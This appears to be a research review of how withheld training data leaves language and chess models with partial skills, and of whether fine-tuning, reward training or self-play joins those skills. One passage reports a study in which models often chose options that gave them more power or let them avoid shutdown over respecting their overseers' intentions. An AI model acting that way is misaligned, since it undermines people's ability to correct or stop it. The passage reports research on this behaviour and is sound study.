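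The formula for thinning is less accurate in these areas. Without adjustment, it missed the measured shifts by 0.26 to 0.80 in log odds for five skills and by 1.7 for a skill in matching nested brackets. Missing data delayed all of these skills, but the size of the delay can be predicted less accurately from the two extreme cases.

Marosi and Antal also trained models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary text, withholding statements of countries' capitals. The most advanced versions later learned the capitals with 1.1% and 1.8% of the data that new models needed. Learning a false list of capitals took 12 times as much data as learning the true one. The three least advanced versions did not reach the required level in the time allowed.

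For another 7-billion-parameter model, they removed about 97% of the documents containing Rust, a programming language. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. After they restored the documents, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. But it had already been trained on some Rust. Counting only Rust text, including that earlier training, the figure is 28%.

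Writing working programs took much longer to recover than predicting the right terms:

| Text read after the return (tokens) | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 63 million | 17% |
| 126 million | 20% |
| 252 million | 29% |
| 500 million | 37% |

After 40 million tokens, the model had closed three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but its programs had not yet improved at all. At the end of the test, the unfiltered model's programs compiled 41% of the time. Someone who measures only one component could therefore conclude that a skill has returned well before the model can use it for a whole task.

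Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, created a larger gap by removing medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. For the largest model, the most effective filter had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with model size, and Marosi and Antal attribute this growth to the fall in corpus support as models improve.

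These results show that a gap in the data can leave a model trained on ordinary text with uneven skills, and that the effect depends on the skill withheld. The chess models learned much of what they needed to answer checks from the remaining games, but Rathi and Radford's models learned too little medicine from the remaining text to do better than guessing on the exams.

### Game records that teach half a skill

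The closest parallel to a Ludo player that never finishes its pieces is a chess program that learned by playing itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an earlier design that left the last part of very long games out of the main training data. The program often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the move limit, and at the worst stage 27–32% of its games reached that limit. These unfinished games gave it unreliable results to learn from, which made its endgames even worse. The design also reduced how far the program searched in those late positions, so the missing data was not the only cause.

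In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a chess model trained on puzzle positions got better at tactics, but its strength in whole games collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the mismatch between the fixed set of puzzles and the positions that arise in the model's own games.

Even records of good play leave gaps, because strong players avoid many positions that weaker players reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites an Othello model that learned a consistent picture of the game from random play, while a similar model trained on championship games did not. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) similarly found that chess models trained on human games rarely broke the rules in familiar positions but were easier to lead into illegal moves after random openings.

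Models can still play legally when some positions are missing from their training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, which did so after researchers removed every game beginning with a particular move, a quarter of all possible games, from its training data. Mészáros and colleagues found a similar result in chess puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces. Their network's only illegal moves in these puzzles came from moving a piece that was shielding the king, which happened in 4 of the 342 positions with such a piece.

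The difference may be that the missing games in these two cases required the same kinds of decisions as the remaining games. In the knight-check test, the model had never trained on any reply to check, and the extra examples covered only some of the ways to respond.

### From small chess models to general models

Model size is probably not the main obstacle to applying these results more widely. Marosi and Antal found almost the same delay in chess models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, and could predict the larger models' results from those of the smaller ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* also found that changes in training data generally affect the predictions of small and large language models in similar ways. But the 7-billion-parameter models in Marosi and Antal's study were trained on less than 4 billion tokens of text, which is very little for models of that size, so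 the results may not hold for models trained on far more.

A bigger difference is that a reply to check is either legal or illegal, whereas a Ludo player often has to choose between two legal moves that serve different aims. Marosi and Antal did not withhold such choices. Their closest measure is how often a model prefers the reply a human played, which reflects some judgement but doesn't show that the reply was good.

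The training data also differs, because a chess record contains every decision in the game and the researchers could leave out one kind and keep the rest. General text probably contains many descriptions of Ludo's rules but few complete records of play. If so, general models have few examples of any kind of Ludo decision, much as the withheld chess models lacked examples of one kind, and their choices depend mostly on what they learned from other text. When in check, the withheld chess models often played moves that would have been normal otherwise. A general model might likewise follow a habit, such as moving its front piece, when the position calls for a different move.

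The best evidence on how general models choose between two attractive options comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of AI behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the text about AI, and asked them what an AI would do in various situations. One option respected the intentions of the people in charge, and the other offered an advantage such as more power or avoiding shutdown.

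The model trained on ordinary text chose the second option 45% of the time. Another model was also trained on invented documents that showed AIs making the first choice and explained why. These documents made up about 1% of its data, and it chose the second option only 9% of the time. On questions that had not been used to write the documents, the rates were 40% for the first model and 6% for the second. The difference remained after both models received the same later training, with rates of 34% and 9% under one of the prompts.

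Text can therefore change which of two options a general model prefers, even in situations that the text doesn't describe. But the same kind of option was right in every question, so a model could do well by learning a single preference. A good Ludo player, however, has to capture an opponent's piece in some positions and finish a piece in others. Tice and colleagues did not test whether text can teach a model when to switch between aims.

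Training after the text-prediction stage can change how a model reaches a decision without much changing the decision itself. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* compared a Qwen2.5 model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Both versions made almost the same choices in small strategic games, which suggests that text-prediction training had largely determined those choices. But the versions differed in whether their internal representations of the payoffs influenced what they chose.

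### Testing the claim about Ludo

Training data could have caused the split between builders and finishers, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A theory based on Ludo text would have to explain why the models learned opposite halves of the strategy when their developers probably used much of the same public text. The habit of moving the front or rear piece fits most of the results without assuming a gap in what the models read about Ludo.

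An experiment like Marosi and Antal's could test whether such gaps are enough to produce the two types. A researcher could have the reference player play many thousands of Ludo games against itself, then train three small models on the full records. The first model would learn from every move. Moves that finish a piece would not count in the second model's training, and moves that bring out a piece would not count in the third's.

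If missing data can cause the split, the model trained without finishing moves should become a builder, the one trained without bring-out moves should become a finisher, and the one trained on everything should do both. Numbering the pieces differently from game to game would keep the researcher from mistaking a preference for a particular number for a strategy. If withholding either kind of move barely changed the profiles, the models would have learned the missing part from the other moves. If even the fully trained model always favoured its front or rear piece, missing examples could not be the cause.

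A positive result would show only that data can produce such profiles. Researchers would need a general model with a public training corpus to find out what happened in that model. They could test it for a builder or finisher profile, find the passages about Ludo in its training data, and train a new copy without them. If the profile stayed the same, the model could not have learned it from those passages. They could also add text that recommends finishing pieces, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. They could then check whether the model finished pieces only when that was the better move, or more often regardless of the position.

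## Whether further training joins partial skills

Marosi and Antal knew which examples their chess models lacked, and a small amount of training on those examples restored the skill. Developers of general models rarely know which examples are missing, so they rely on broader training to fill the gaps and to teach a model when to use each part of a skill. How well that works depends on the training signal. A game record shows which move a player chose, a scoring program rates the move, and the game's result shows only who won.

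### Averaging over players' mistakes

Imitation can produce better play than any of the players it copies, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose three players each go wrong in one of three positions:

| Position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

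Each of the three players chooses the right move in 67% of positions, but the majority's move is always right. A model that learns from equal numbers of their games will give the right move a probability of about 67% in every position. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, so it also scores about 67%. At a temperature near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move and scores nearly 100%. However, if all three players made the same mistake, the model would make it every time.

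Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can play chess better than the players whose games it learned from. They trained small models to predict the text of Lichess games, without showing them the board or the players' ratings. Each model saw only games by players rated below a set limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

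Most of the improvement came from a minority of positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if the model was avoiding occasional blunders.

The model with a rating limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because these players chose more similar moves in the same position. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame.

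### Combining players with different strengths

Averaging removes scattered errors, but sources with partial skills, such as a builder and a finisher, make systematic ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can still beat all its sources if each source plays perfectly in its own kind of situation and randomly in the others. With two sources and two legal moves, the source that specializes in the situation gives the right move a probability of 100% and the other gives it 50%. The average is 75%, so the right move is the most probable.

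Ludo's builders and finishers do not choose randomly outside their strengths. If one source always finishes a piece and the other always captures, each move averages 50%, so the model has no majority to follow.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a condition that would break the tie, which is that each source appears more often in the situations it handles well. If finishers supplied three quarters of the examples in which a player could finish, the model would learn to finish 75% of the time. Written advice may meet this condition, since people tend to write about what they know. Game records may not, because a player who neglects to finish a piece will often get another chance, so the data could contain more bad choices than good ones.

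Abreu and colleagues tested their ideas on invented facts. In one test, 100 simulated experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Accuracy was nearly perfect with enough specialists who wrote mainly about their own areas, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

Combining facts from two experts was much harder. A question might require one fact to identify a person and another to say where that person lives, and no single expert knew both. A model with one billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact first. This model needed practice in combining facts as well as the separate facts themselves. It had trained on 80,000 examples that combined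 two facts from the same expert, and accuracy was lower with fewer such examples.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) fine-tunes a separate chess model on each of several grandmasters' games and trains another component to choose among these models according to the position. This design beat a simple average of the models' weights by up to three points on a scale where the individual models scored between 57.8 and 65.6. It also beat the same design with the games shuffled among the models, so the differences between grandmasters were useful. But all the grandmasters were strong players, so combining their skills is an easier problem than combining those of two half-skilled players.

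### Rewarding good chess moves

A chess engine can supply the value of each move, which game records leave out. *ChessArena* used this signal to train Qwen3-8B, which initially played worse than random. It first fine-tuned the model on discussions of chess and on selected moves from other models' games, including the reasoning behind those moves. It then used reward training in which Stockfish evaluated the model's moves.

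| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, with legal moves listed | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Picks one of the three best moves, with legal moves listed | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| Picks one of the three best moves, no list | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| Picks a legal move, no list | 10% | 66% | 88% |

A random player had a rating of 1524, and Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, had 2220. The last rise in the model's rating is only about 1.5 standard errors, but the rise from 23% to 40% was measured on 1,000 positions and is too large to be chance.

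The parts of the skill improved unevenly. In a separate test, the model had to list every legal move for one piece. After fine-tuning, 52% of the moves it listed were legal, and reward training raised this only to 53%. Yet the model played legal moves much more often in the main test. It also solved 10.5% of puzzles, compared with 75% for Maia-1100.

*ChessArena* suggests that the model may still depend on memorization, because it plays poorly without a list of legal moves. Trouble reading the board could also explain the poor play. Even after reward training, the model correctly identified the piece on a given square only 79% of the time.

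*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward signals on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first gave 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The second gave the estimated chance of winning after the move. If the best move leaves an 80% chance of winning, a move that leaves 75% and a blunder that leaves 10% both earn 0 under the first signal, but 0.75 and 0.10 under the second.

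The second signal usually worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful from the first. But none of the models solved much more than 25–30% of the puzzles, while chess programs rated 1800 solve about 67%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of reasoning from o3, a stronger model, did not raise this limit.

Hwang and colleagues think the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models could write down the resulting position. This is a harsh test, because one misplaced piece makes the answer wrong. But the versions trained to follow instructions were also barely better than chance at choosing the better of two moves, scoring 52–54%.

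A later experiment supports this explanation by varying the pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of different sizes on different numbers of human games, then gave them reward training on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after the same amount of reward training. The absolute correlations between the two rankings were 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also tended to improve faster.

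In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reward training reduced a chess model's illegal moves and stopped its false claims of checkmate, but the quality of its moves still levelled off, as in earlier work. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* argues that fine-tuning and reward training can work well if the training examples convey a chess engine's knowledge.

Some language models, including C1-4B in Tang's comparison and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, have since scored well above 30% on other sets of puzzles. The scores are not directly comparable, but 25–30% looks like a limit of particular models and training methods, not of language models in general.

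### Self-play and transfer

In self-play, a model plays both sides of a game and learns from the results, so it needs neither records of human games nor an engine. SPIRAL, a 2025 method, trained a model this way on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and improved its results on reasoning tests. *Stratagem* (2026) objects that rewarding only the final result tends to teach tricks that work in only one game.

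*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended SPIRAL's three games to 29 families of games, most of them written by a language model. A larger model first played the games against itself. Smaller models learned to copy its reasoning and moves, then improved through their own self-play. The table shows the average score of one smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of changes.

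| Training material | After copying | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | – |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| 29 families of games | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Reasoning problems, no games | 60.8 | – |

Most of the gain came from training the small model to copy the larger one, and training on reasoning problems helped nearly as much as training on games. The larger model's written reasoning was essential, as the small model's average fell to 28.8 when it copied only the moves.

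Copying recorded games raised scores by 28.5 points in logic, 18.9 in tracking, 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge. Self-play then added 6.5 points in logic, where it helped most. With the same number of recorded games, the average score after copying rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

The self-play stage also depended on how the researchers assigned credit. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and each move receives:

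credit = result − expected result − λ × value of the position

The expected result accounts for games that favour one side. The value of the position ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the expected result is 0.2 and the fixed weight λ is 0.5. If the model wins, a move from a good position (0.6) gets a credit of 1 − 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5, while a move from a bad position (−0.6) gets 1 − 0.2 − (0.5 × −0.6) = 1.1. Subtracting these terms reduces the effect of luck and easy positions, but a blunder still gets positive credit if the model wins.

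Self-play raised the average from 62.5 to 64.9 with this method, but only to 62.7 with SPIRAL's method on the same games. The gains also varied between models, from 0.3 to 2.8 points.

None of the 13 tests is a game, so these results do not show that practice in one game improves play in another. *ChessArena* has the same limitation. Its chess-trained model improved on some coding, mathematics and logic tests, which suggests that some of what it learned was general, but these tests involve no opponent.

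### New combinations or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward training creates new combinations of skills or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, which is 81% when *p* is 10%. Raising *p* to 60% makes the model much more useful but adds little to what it could already find with repeated attempts.

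Yue and colleagues used this kind of comparison in 2025 and found that, given enough attempts, models without reward training matched or beat models with it. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. Reward training clearly raised the share of puzzles that their models solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models, it barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts.

#### Learning when to use each strategy

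*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for builders and finishers. The experiment used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, much as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of steps, and the model had to find the result. Others gave the result, and the model had to find the starting number.

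A forward strategy, which works through the steps in order, suits the first kind, and a backward strategy, which undoes them, suits the second. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on examples of one strategy or both, then used reward training on longer problems. These are the scores on the longer problems before and after reward training:

| Strategies in the examples | Find the result: before | After | Find the start: before | After |
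|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97% | 99% | 11% | 11% |
| Backward only | 12% | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Both | 64% | 97% | 27% | 94% |

The models that had learned one strategy still scored only 11–12% on the other kind of problem, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 possible answers. The model that had learned both strategies initially chose between them at random. Reward training quickly taught it which one to use, and further training made it better at carrying them out.

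On this evidence, reward training can join two halves of a skill if the model already has both, but it does not teach the model a half it lacks. But choosing a strategy was easier here than in Ludo, because each problem's wording shows which strategy fits, while a Ludo player has to judge from the board.

#### Learning to combine steps

The strongest evidence that further training can combine separate skills is a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026). They taught models separate functions that transform text, but withheld examples that applied one function to the output of another. For instance, a model might learn to reverse a word and to double its last letter, but never see an example that did both. Reward training then taught the models to combine functions, and this ability carried over to new settings.

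Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result when they chained arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. Reward training greatly improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the fine-tuning examples included chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had learned to solve the separate problems. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

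Different starting success rates could explain the disagreement. The training method in *Select and Improve* compares eight attempts at the same problem, so it has nothing to reinforce if all eight fail. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once in eight attempts on fewer than 1% of problems. Yuan's models may have started with enough occasional successes to learn from.

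Training a model on partial skills separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Reinforcement learning on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Models trained on sequences got better at them, and did about as well on single operations as models trained only on those.

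Part of He and colleagues' explanation is that small errors add up over a sequence. A model that performs each step correctly 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Earlier steps also create situations that never appear when a model practises one step at a time. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed on problems that needed both.

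Training on combined problems can help a model solve combinations it has not seen. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems improved results on three-part ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with new arrangements of steps, but some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

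#### Rare good moves and strengthened mistakes

Shen and colleagues' chess results fit both sides of the dispute. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Whether such a move counts as new depends partly on how "new" is defined, because a move with a probability of 4% would already appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time.

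On hard puzzles, the training also strengthened some wrong moves. The same could happen to a model trained to play Ludo. If it won many games while always capturing an opponent's piece instead of moving its own piece home, reward training could reinforce that habit, even if moving the piece home would have won more often.

To learn otherwise, the builder would sometimes have to finish a piece and see the results. The Ludo test used temperature 0, so it shows only that finishing was never DeepSeek-Chat's first choice when it could capture. If the model gave finishing a probability of 10%, ordinary self-play would produce many examples to learn from. If the probability were close to zero, training would probably need to add examples of finishing or reward the model for trying neglected moves, as Schmied and colleagues did with buttons.
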